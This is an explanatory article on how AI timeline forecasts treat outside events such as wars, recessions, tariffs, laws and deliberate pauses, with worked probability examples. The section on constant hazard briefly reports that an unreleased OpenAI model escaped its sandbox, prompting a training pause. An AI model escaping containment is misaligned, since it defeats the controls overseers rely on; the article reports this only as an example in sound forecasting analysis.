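# How AI timeline forecasts account for war, regulation, recession and state intervention

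## What a timeline forecast is, and where outside events can enter it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most of the work behind such estimates concerns how fast AI systems improve, how much computing power their developers can buy, and how far the systems can take over their own development. Wars, recessions, laws and state programmes also change the speed of AI development. Some forecasters deliberately leave these outside events out, while others try to quantify their effects.

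### The milestone and the date

A milestone is the level of ability that a forecast is about. One example is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The three work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular timeline forecasts. Other milestones cover a wider range of work. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

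Careful forecasters give an arrival distribution instead of a single date. This is the probability, for each date, that AI has reached the milestone by then. *My AI Opinions* puts the probability of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so its median, the date at which the probability reaches one half, is 2034. In the essay's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031. The median is later because the distribution includes some very late dates, with no equally early dates to balance them, since AGI cannot arrive in the past.

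Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks ten futures are equally likely, with the milestone arriving in 2028, 2029, 2029, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2042, 2055 and 2088. The most likely year (the mode) is 2029, the median is 2032 and the mean is 2040. Now suppose a war delays the milestone by ten years in every future where it has not yet arrived.

| | Most likely year | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
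| No war | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |
| War in 2030 | 2029 | 2042 | 2046 |
| War in 2035 | 2029 | 2032 | 2044 |

The same ten-year delay can move the forecast date by ten years, by four or six, or not at all, depending on when the delay starts and which number the forecaster reports. If the milestone never arrives in the last of the ten futures, the mean is undefined, but the median doesn't change. Forecasters who allow for that possibility set aside a never-arrives mass, which is the probability that the milestone doesn't arrive at all, or doesn't arrive within the period they model.

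Journalists have confused the most likely year in a forecast (the mode) with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario of rapid AI progress, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared that old mode with a newer figure based on medians, which makes the forecast seem to have changed more than it did. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, treated the distinction loosely in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that the team wrote down what it thought most likely, and that one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

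The late, thinly spread part of a distribution is its tail. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years for the first two. The AI Futures Project told a reader on its blog that this is partly because growth in computing power and human labour is projected to slow over time, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. Outside events also have more time to affect milestones in the tail. There are three years in which a war could disrupt progress towards a milestone that would otherwise arrive in 2029, and almost thirty for one that would otherwise arrive in 2055.

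Forecasts have since moved earlier. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They meant an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team. If they are right, a war or recession that begins in 2029 will come too late to affect that milestone.

### Three kinds of forecast

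**Extrapolated trends.** The forecaster measures something that tracks AI ability, estimates its growth rate and extends the line until it reaches the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, do this with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

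months to arrival = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That puts arrival at about May 2028. The calculation has no term for a recession or a war, so an outside event can affect the forecast only by changing the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months instead of five, arrival moves to early 2029.

**Compute-centric models.** Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI, measured in operations. These models treat it as the engine of progress, in roughly this form:

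effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of use

Suppose that in one year spending doubles, a dollar comes to buy 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation. Effective compute then grows 8.4-fold. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires and when developers will have it. The AI Futures Project describes a series of such models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used the human brain to estimate the compute required, had a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added the automation of AI research, gave 2040 with its original settings, and GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034. Outside events are easier to include in these models, because a recession affects spending and a blockade of chip exports affects how many operations a dollar buys.

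Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets pool many people's estimates. The answers depend heavily on the question. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Respondents can also agree about the technology but disagree about the date. Epoch AI, analysing a survey of forecasts for 2025, notes that someone may expect a late date without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level ability. A pooled median also doesn't show which outside events respondents considered. Some may have allowed for a war over Taiwan while others never thought of one.

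Forecasters often do not fully believe their own models, so they may publish both a within-model forecast, which is the model's output, and an all-things-considered forecast, which is what they believe after accounting for whatever the model omits. Epoch AI made the same distinction in an older review of timeline models, warning that the weights its staff gave each model did not necessarily match their all-things-considered timelines.

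### Interruptions, responses and boosts

An interruption is an event outside the technical process that slows or stops progress towards the milestone. It is exogenous if it would have happened regardless of AI progress. The Iran war, which began in February 2026, is the closest recent example. Chipmakers use helium to cool chips during manufacture, and Qatar produces about 30% of the world's supply. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported in October that the world was still short of helium seven months after Iran struck a gas plant in Qatar and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. Taiwan's chipmakers were vulnerable because nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026).

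It is much less clear whether the shortage has delayed AI at all. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix said early in the war that its stocks and varied suppliers left "almost no chance" of any effect, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any company shutting a plant. A company's reassurance to the press is weak evidence, but the case does show that the chance of an event is separate from the length of the delay it causes, so a forecaster could have predicted the war correctly and still got its effect on AI wrong.

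Endogenous events are those that AI progress causes or makes more likely. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped training its frontier models on the live internet because of "significant risks" (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The restriction may cause little or no delay, but it is a response to risks in the technology, and a less capable technology would have given OpenAI less reason to impose it. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is a smaller example of the same mechanism. They conclude that AI research will probably be automated in 2027, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause. A forecaster can treat an earthquake as equally likely in fast and slow futures, but a pause is more likely in the fast ones, so a single probability for all futures will be too low for the fast ones and too high for the slow ones.

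A boost is an outside event that speeds up progress. In June 2026, for example, the White House told government bodies to adopt AI faster, through an executive order and a national security memorandum. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, ranks these among the most ambitious AI directives in American history.

One event can both slow down and speed up AI development. The war that cut off the helium also led the administration to ask Congress for $87.6 billion, including $67.15 billion for the military (Zengerle, 2026, *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*). The request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", some of which could pay for AI. But the Pentagon buys most of its command software from operations and maintenance accounts, which Lackey argues the war had drained. (Lackey's company sells such software, as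 the article discloses.) So the war threatened chip supply, drained one source of money for military AI and may have opened another. A forecaster who files the war under "interruptions" and assigns it a delay leaves out the possible new funding.

### Capability and deployment

The White House orders concern the use of AI, and the helium shortage concerns chipmaking. The milestone being forecast determines which of them matters. A capability milestone marks when a system able to do the work exists, perhaps only in a laboratory, while a deployment milestone marks when people and firms use such systems for that work.

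*My AI Opinions* separates AI's capability from its adoption with what it calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability on gaps longer than ten years. But the essay doesn't list regulation among the reasons AGI itself might arrive late, which are technical, such as a shortage of compute or a failure of AI to learn continuously. The essay expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields before ordinary offices have finished adopting human-level AI.

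A law that forbids AI to do legal or medical work would therefore postpone the automation of those jobs, perhaps by many years, but might not change the date when AI becomes capable of doing them. It could still delay the capability if lost sales left AI companies with less to spend on compute. A cap on the size of training runs would delay the capability first and the automation of jobs afterwards. The effect of a law also depends on how a forecast defines its milestone. The Automated Coder is defined by what a company would prefer to do, so a law against dismissing programmers would not delay it, even though the programmers would keep their jobs.

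### Five places for an outside event

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2035 if there is no major war, and puts the chance of such a war before then at 20%. The war can enter the forecast in five places.

An outside event can enter a forecast through the question's assumptions. For example, a forecaster might publish 60% and add "if there is no major war". Lifland and colleagues do this with policy when they forecast 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecast then leaves out the event's effect, so a reader who wants to know what will happen has to estimate how likely the event is and how much it would change the timeline.

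A war can enter a forecast as a separate probability. If AI has a 60% chance of arriving by a fixed deadline without a war, and the chance of no war is 80%, multiplying the two gives 48%. This treats the 20% chance of war as a derailment probability, the chance that an interruption pushes arrival past the deadline. The result is correct only if every such war would cause that much delay.

A war can enter a forecast through the model's inputs. The forecaster gives the war a hazard rate, which is the chance that it starts in a given year if it hasn't already. The forecaster then either reduces chip supply in the simulated years after it starts or draws a delay from a probability distribution of possible delays. The forecast then depends on when the war starts and how quickly chip factories recover. This method takes the most work, and it needs numbers that nobody has measured well.

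An outside event can be the condition in a conditional question. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of war, and gives AI a 60% chance of making the deadline without a war and a 30% chance with one. The combined figure is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, six points above the 48% given by 0.8 × 60% alone. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked conditional questions in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. One question was how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. The condition in that question is a test result, but it could also be a war or a law.

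An outside event can also enter at the end, as a judgmental adjustment, when the forecaster changes the model's output by hand. Forecasters call the change a haircut when it makes the forecast later or less confident. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data. If Lifland had not stated those reasons, a reader could not tell whether the extra year and a half stood for data, war or general caution. A forecaster who leaves the reasons unstated could also easily count the same war twice, once by cutting chip supply inside the model and again in the haircut.

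## Forecasts that assume no interruption, and forecasts that do not

An unconditional forecast gives the probability that AI reaches a milestone by a certain date, whatever else happens. Many published dates come from conditional forecasts, which give the probability that AI reaches the milestone by that date if no interruption occurs first. If T is the arrival date and t is the deadline, the unconditional forecast is P(T ≤ t) and the conditional one is P(T ≤ t | no interruption before t). The conditional probability is usually higher, because most interruptions cause delay.

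A forecast can be all-things-considered and still be conditional. For example, the November 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown. They adjusted it by hand to correct for mistakes in the model, but not to account for the chance of a pause.

### The clause in AI Impacts' surveys

The research group AI Impacts has helped run three large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Before estimating when it would arrive, respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

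The no-interruption clause is at least as old as the 2016 survey, which the 2022 survey repeated almost unchanged. When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it noted that the dates from both surveys depended on the clause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. With the clause in place, the researchers gave machine intelligence a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

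Respondents could read the clause in different ways. A nuclear war would clearly disrupt human science, but a law that capped AI training runs would not disrupt biology or physics, so one respondent might include the chance of such a law in the forecast while another excluded it. The clause also rules out only negative disruption, so respondents could still assume a boost such as a state crash programme.

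The 2023 survey also asked a separate group of respondents when machines would be able to do every human job. This question did not include the clause, and the 50% date was 2116, almost seventy years later. Grace and colleagues list the missing clause as one possible reason for the gap, but it probably explains only a small part of it. Suppose respondents would have given full automation an 80% chance by 2116 if nothing disrupted science. For disruption alone to lower that to 50%, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that delayed automation past 2116 at 37.5% or more.

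Other features of the wording had large effects too. All respondents to the machine-intelligence question had read the clause, but the 50% date was 17 years away for those who gave a year for each probability and 34 years away for those who gave a probability for each year. The jobs question also covered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before asking respondents to name a job that machines would take over last, which may have made full automation seem more remote.

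### What the AI 2027 forecast assumed

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set out the modelling behind *AI 2027*. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The caption to their main figure states three assumptions:

- no large-scale catastrophe, such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war
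- no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves
- no significant disruption to supply chains

This is more precise than the survey clause, but it leaves out some important events. A recession is not on the list, so the forecast should already allow for the chance that investment falls. The same goes for a conventional war that doesn't interrupt chip supply.

Lifland's median was 2027 in one of the document's models, but 2030 in its all-things-considered forecast, which was meant to allow for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

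People often drop the condition when they shorten a forecast. The November post from Lifland and colleagues is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and its assumption about a slowdown appears only in the text. Nine days later, Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", again with no condition. In the spoken statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate their research by the end of 2028. Senators who heard only that statement could not have known whether the estimate allowed for new laws.

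Some conditions concern how AI is used rather than how it is developed. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to mean, among other things, that AI could automate a substantial share of the white-collar work that Americans can do remotely, if regulation did not prevent it. On that reading, a law barring AI from accounting work would not make the prediction wrong.

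### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to make all their forecasts from then on conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", and edited the materials to match.

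This makes their earlier forecasts harder to interpret. In January the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. The newspaper could not have stated what that forecast was conditional on, because the forecasters had not agreed on a condition. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If a forecaster had allowed for slowdowns in April but not in August, part of any change between those two forecasts would come from the new definition.

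The group says it gives a conditional date because this is "more informative" than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. This is a good reason when the reader could cause the slowdown. In the Senate testimony, Kokotajlo suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of compute they spend on AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10%. A senator considering this needs to know when AI research would be automated without that cut. An unconditional date would already include some chance that the Senate acts, so the more likely the Senate was to act, the later the date would be and the less urgent action would seem.

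Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. The same may be true of people who model software progress, and a conditional forecast lets them keep to what they know best.

But most people who use forecasts cannot slow AI down. A student choosing a profession or a pension fund choosing investments wants to know when AI will actually arrive. If forecasters publish only the conditional date, the student has to estimate the chance of a pause, which the forecasters probably know more about. One reader of the August post asked for a second group to publish regular updates on governance and policy, calling it "half the battle".

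The complaint supports publishing more numbers but gives little reason to drop the conditional date. The AI Futures Project already estimates how much particular policies would delay AI. To produce an unconditional forecast, it would also have to estimate how likely governments and companies are to adopt them.

Some forecasters have allowed for disruptions from the start. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Matthew Barnett described a timeline model that allowed for coordinated delays, catastrophes and a 15% chance that its basic approach was wrong. Another forecaster welcomed this and replied that everyone should separate forecasts that assume no major disruption from unconditional ones. Barnett's allowances made his forecast unconditional, but they combined outside events with doubts about the model. A reader who was more worried about war than Barnett, but equally confident in the model, would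 need separate allowances for the two to adjust the forecast.

### Converting a conditional forecast

The law of total probability, used earlier to combine forecasts with and without a war, turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by 2035 without an interruption and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of an interruption is 25%. Then:

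P(by 2035) = 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 45% + 5% = 50%

The risk of an interruption lowers the forecast by the probability of the interruption times the difference it would make, which here is 0.25 × 40 = 10 percentage points. If that probability were 50%, the forecast would fall by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

A reader who has only the 60% forecast, which assumes no interruption, and who puts the chance of an interruption at 25% can still work out a range without knowing how much damage an interruption would do. The overall chance of arrival by 2035 would be 45% if an interruption always prevented it, and 60% if an interruption made no difference.

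This method works for probabilities but not for medians. Suppose the same forecaster gives these figures for other years:

| Milestone reached by | Without an interruption | With an interruption | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 14% | 41% |
| 2035 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 2060 | 86% | 50% | 77% |

The median is 2032 without an interruption and 2060 with one. Averaging those two years with weights of 75% and 25% gives 2039, but the unconditional median is 2035. Readers can't calculate the unconditional median from the two conditional medians alone, so forecasters have a reason to publish whole distributions.

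### Tariffs and short pauses

The conversion depends on a clear definition of an interruption. A tariff on chips is a difficult case. In the earlier example of a compute-centric model, effective compute grew 8.4-fold a year. A 25% tariff, if buyers paid all of it, would mean that a dollar bought only 80% as many operations. With the same budget, developers would need this long to make up the loss:

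log(1.25) ÷ log(8.4) ≈ 0.10 years, or between five and six weeks

A 100% tariff would cause a delay of about four months. The delay would happen only once, because growth would then continue at the same rate from a lower level. It could be longer, since developers with less compute can run fewer experiments and may improve their methods more slowly. It could also be shorter, since chips are only part of what developers pay for.

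Anthropic provided a real case at the end of November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. The company put off one large training run by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

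A six-week pause may delay AI less than a moderate tariff, though the two estimates come from very different models. A shorter delay can matter more if it is repeated. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if the company did this with every model as AI took over its research, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay that milestone by about two months and could determine whether a forecast of "2027" turns out right.

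Whether any of these events would breach a forecast's condition depends on the wording. The table applies four published conditions literally.

| Condition | Nuclear war | Deep recession | 25% chip tariff | Six-week training delay at one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "major negative disruption" to human science | Breach | Unclear | No breach | No breach |
| The *AI 2027* caption | Breach | No breach | Unclear | Breach |
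| "As fast as is technically feasible" | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| "No substantial deliberate slowdown" | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The same research group wrote the last two conditions three months apart, and their entries are opposite in every column. The August wording, taken literally, describes a world that will almost certainly never exist, since companies always face some shortage of money or rule. Under the November wording, a nuclear war would be an ordinary part of the forecast, because nobody would start one to slow AI down. The forecasters presumably meant something between the two. In August, they gave the example of government intervention to slow AI.

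It is safer to define an interruption as an observable event, such as a law that caps training compute, or a fall of more than half in Taiwan's chip exports that lasts three months. Smaller events such as tariffs then remain part of the ordinary uncertainty about growth in compute. An interruption could instead be defined by its effect, for example as anything that delays the milestone by more than six months. But nobody can observe when the milestone would have arrived without the interruption, so it would be hard to tell whether one had occurred, and forecasters could blame any late arrival on one.

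### What peace implies about the speed of AI

Fast AI progress can provoke interruptions such as pauses, so a long stretch without one is some evidence that progress has been slow. Suppose the technology advances fast enough to reach the milestone by 2035 without interruption in 50 of 100 possible futures, and too slowly in the other 50. Interruptions happen in 40% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones, and always delay the milestone past 2035.

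| | Fast technology | Slow technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Not interrupted | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

AI reaches the milestone by 2035 in 30 of the 75 peaceful futures, or 40%. If a forecaster imagines removing the interruptions from all 100 futures, the milestone arrives by 2035 in 50 of them, or 50%. Either figure could be called "the forecast without interruptions", but only the 40% gives the correct result in the conversion, 0.75 × 40% = 30%. Using 50% gives 37.5%.

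The opposite can happen if the condition is that no war occurs before the milestone arrives. If the chance of war is 3% each year, the chance of avoiding war until the milestone is 94% if it is two years away and 54% if it is twenty years away. Futures that meet this condition therefore tend to be ones in which AI arrives early.

A forecast of progress "as fast as is technically feasible" is closer to the 50% figure, because it assumes that nobody interferes with the technology. To make it unconditional, a forecaster has to convert it separately for fast and slow futures.

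## How often interruptions come, how long they delay, and whether AI never arrives

To adjust a forecast that assumes no interruptions, a reader needs to know how likely an interruption is before the milestone and how much delay it would cause. The further away the milestone is, the more likely an interruption becomes.

### A model of rate and delay

Let T0 be the number of years the milestone would take without interruption, h the hazard rate, and D the delay that each interruption causes. If N interruptions happen along the way, the arrival time is:

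T = T0 + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N

Suppose that h stays constant, that one interruption doesn't make another more likely, and that progress resumes at its old speed afterwards. Then:

P(at least one interruption) = 1 − exp(−h × T0)

mean total delay = h × T0 × mean D

The term exp(−h × T0) is the chance of going T0 years without an interruption. At a hazard of 3% a year, it is about 0.97^T0. The table uses that hazard and a five-year delay, both chosen only for illustration.

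| | T0 = 3 years | T0 = 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one interruption | 9% | 26% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.4% | 4% |
| Mean total delay | About 5 months | 1.5 years |
| Median arrival | Year 3 | Year 10 |
| 90th percentile of arrival | Year 3 | Year 15 |

The same risk adds more than three times as much delay to the longer timeline. The median doesn't move in either case because most futures contain no interruption. It would move only if T0 were longer than about 23 years, because an interruption would then be more likely than not. A forecaster who reports only "ten years" leaves out a one-in-four chance that AI arrives at least five years later.

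The median does not move in this example partly because T0 is a single known number. If T0 is instead equally likely to be any length from 0 to 20 years, its median is still 10 years, but the interruptions move the median arrival to about 11.2 years. This happens because they delay some arrivals from just before year 10 until after it. If T0 is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 6 years, the median moves by less than two months. T0 is uncertain in real forecasts, so interruptions should usually move their medians a little, and should move the medians of short timelines least.

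The mean delay can also mislead, so a forecaster who wants to describe the tail needs the whole delay distribution. Suppose nine in ten interruptions delay AI by one year and the tenth delays it by 41 years. The average is still five years, and with T0 = 10 the mean total delay is still 1.5 years. But the chance of a total delay of five years or more falls from 26% to about 3%, and in those cases AI arrives about four decades late.

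### The chance that AI never arrives

Some events could prevent the milestone altogether. Let q be the never-arrives mass, and let F(t) be the probability that AI reaches the milestone by date t in the futures where it reaches it at all. Then:

P(arrival by t) = (1 − q) × F(t)

If q is 20%, the median is the date when 0.8 × F(t) reaches 50%, or F(t) reaches 62.5%. In the earlier example, where the forecast without interruptions reached 50% in 2032 and 60% in 2035, the median would move from 2032 to a little after 2035. The forecast would have no 90th percentile, because the total probability of arrival never rises above 80%. If q were above 50%, it would have no median either.

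A forecaster might use q for the probability of a permanent ban, of civilisation collapsing, or of the milestone being technically out of reach. In some models, q is just the share of simulations that had not reached the milestone by the time they ended.

The formula suits technical impossibility best, because an impossible milestone is impossible whether the forecaster expected it in three years or in fifty. A ban or a collapse can prevent AI only if it happens first, so it is more likely to stop a late arrival than an early one. A 1% annual chance of a permanent stop would prevent about 3% of arrivals due in three years, 10% of those due in ten years and 39% of those due in fifty. Using a single q for all dates would make the near-term forecast too pessimistic, the long-term forecast too optimistic, or both.

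The meaning of q also affects how a forecaster should react when AI is late. Suppose q is 20% and AI has not arrived by the date when F reaches 90%. The chance that it never will is then:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

This is reasonable if q stands for impossibility, because a long wait is evidence that the milestone can't be reached. If q stands for a ban, the forecaster can check directly whether governments have passed one.

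An older model from Epoch AI shows how the treatment of this probability mass can change a published forecast. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if people deployed it widely. Each simulation draws a compute requirement at random, and transformative AI arrives when projected effective compute exceeds it. With the default settings, this happens by 2030 in 57% of simulations, by 2050 in 85% and by 2100 in 91%.

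The remaining 9% of simulations contain no war or ban. The model caps algorithmic efficiency, the gains from specialised chips, and the share of world output that anyone can spend on a training run. Growth slows near these caps, so a simulation with a high requirement may still fall short of it in 2100. It might meet the requirement later, such as in 2130, or it might never do so.

Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the distribution so that all of it fell within this century. Anyone who used those charts to plan for a late arrival was relying on a forecast that excluded any arrival after 2100. Rescaling the current figures the same way would mean dividing them by 0.91. The chance of arrival by 2030 would rise only from 57% to 63%, but the 90th percentile would move from 2084 to before 2050.

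In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic gave several 90th percentiles only as later than 2050. Four days after publication, they changed the 90th percentile in Lifland's all-things-considered forecast from 2050 to later than 2050. That label covers both 2051 and never, so a reader can use it to check a median but can't calculate a mean or estimate q. In May 2025, Lifland revised the two underlying models and gave their 90th percentiles as 2052 and 2095.

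### How long an interruption lasts and how much it delays

In the model, D is the delay to the milestone, which can be much shorter or longer than the interruption. For example, Anthropic's six-week training delay has a modelled effect on the milestone of only two to three days. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company moved the run from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

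A rough formula connects the two lengths:

delay ≈ length of interruption × share of progress stopped

Two or three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the project's model implies that roughly 94% of progress towards dangerous capabilities continued during that time.

Lifland gives the main reason, which is that Anthropic postponed the pretraining run "while not stopping R&D". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. While the company waits, it can still look for better algorithms, with help from its existing models, and use what it finds when the run begins in January.

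The company can also improve existing models without new pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that after pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train models to solve science problems and write code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. He acknowledges that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note the same weakness. They support the idea but think other ways of slowing AI would work better.

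In the announcement, Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because he is comparing them with the lead of one American company over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A company can give up a large part of its lead while the technology itself arrives only two or three days later. If the milestone counts as reached when any company gets there, a pause at one company may not delay it at all, because a rival might have reached it first anyway.

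The two-to-three-day figure is also a median. If the postponed run would have produced the first dangerous model, the delay could be close to the full six weeks. Such cases could matter to a policymaker but barely change the median.

The waiting period that Amodei has proposed for new models can delay AI by more than its own length. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how long this rule would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans. Lifland's estimates cover two earlier milestones.

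| Interruption | Milestone | Modelled delay | Delay ÷ length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | About 0.06 | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 1 | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 2 | Lifland |
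| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 | Gould and Bostock |

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each wait slows work on the next one. Later milestones are delayed more because more waits come before them. Each wait adds less than the full 14 or 60 days to the delay because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

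All these figures come from versions of one model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. For the longer wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A company that could exempt small updates would lose less time.

Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's hope that slowing down might provide "even an extra year or two". If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, a one-year delay would require every model to wait almost six months. This is only a rough estimate, since companies would probably change how they released models under such a rule.

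D is the delay in AI's arrival, so entering the length of the interruption instead is a mistake. Suppose a forecaster expects one six-week pretraining delay a year for three years. Entering six weeks each time adds about four months to the timeline, whereas entering a delay in arrival of two or three days adds about a week. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also defines its policy goal in terms of arrival. Pacing means controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed, which a long pause in one activity may barely affect.

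### Constant hazard, independence and full recovery

The simple model assumes that the hazard rate is the same every year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AI progress itself causes such pauses, so their hazard rate rises as AI advances.

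This weakens the conclusion that short timelines are safer from interruption. That conclusion holds for events that arise independently of AI progress. But if each step in AI's ability carries its own risk of a pause, however quickly the step comes, then a three-year path and a ten-year path through the same steps would face the same total risk of a pause.

A forecaster may also be unsure of the hazard rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. The chance of an interruption is then 24% over ten years and 66% over fifty. Using the 3% average instead gives 26% and 78%, because it ignores the possibility that the rate is only 1%. The error from using the average is therefore small for a milestone expected soon and larger for a distant one.

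Interruptions may not be independent either. Kaplan describes Pachocki as proposing that each company commit not to cross common limits until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If several companies adopted the same limit, it could stop all of them within a short period. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss and offering to work on shared measures.

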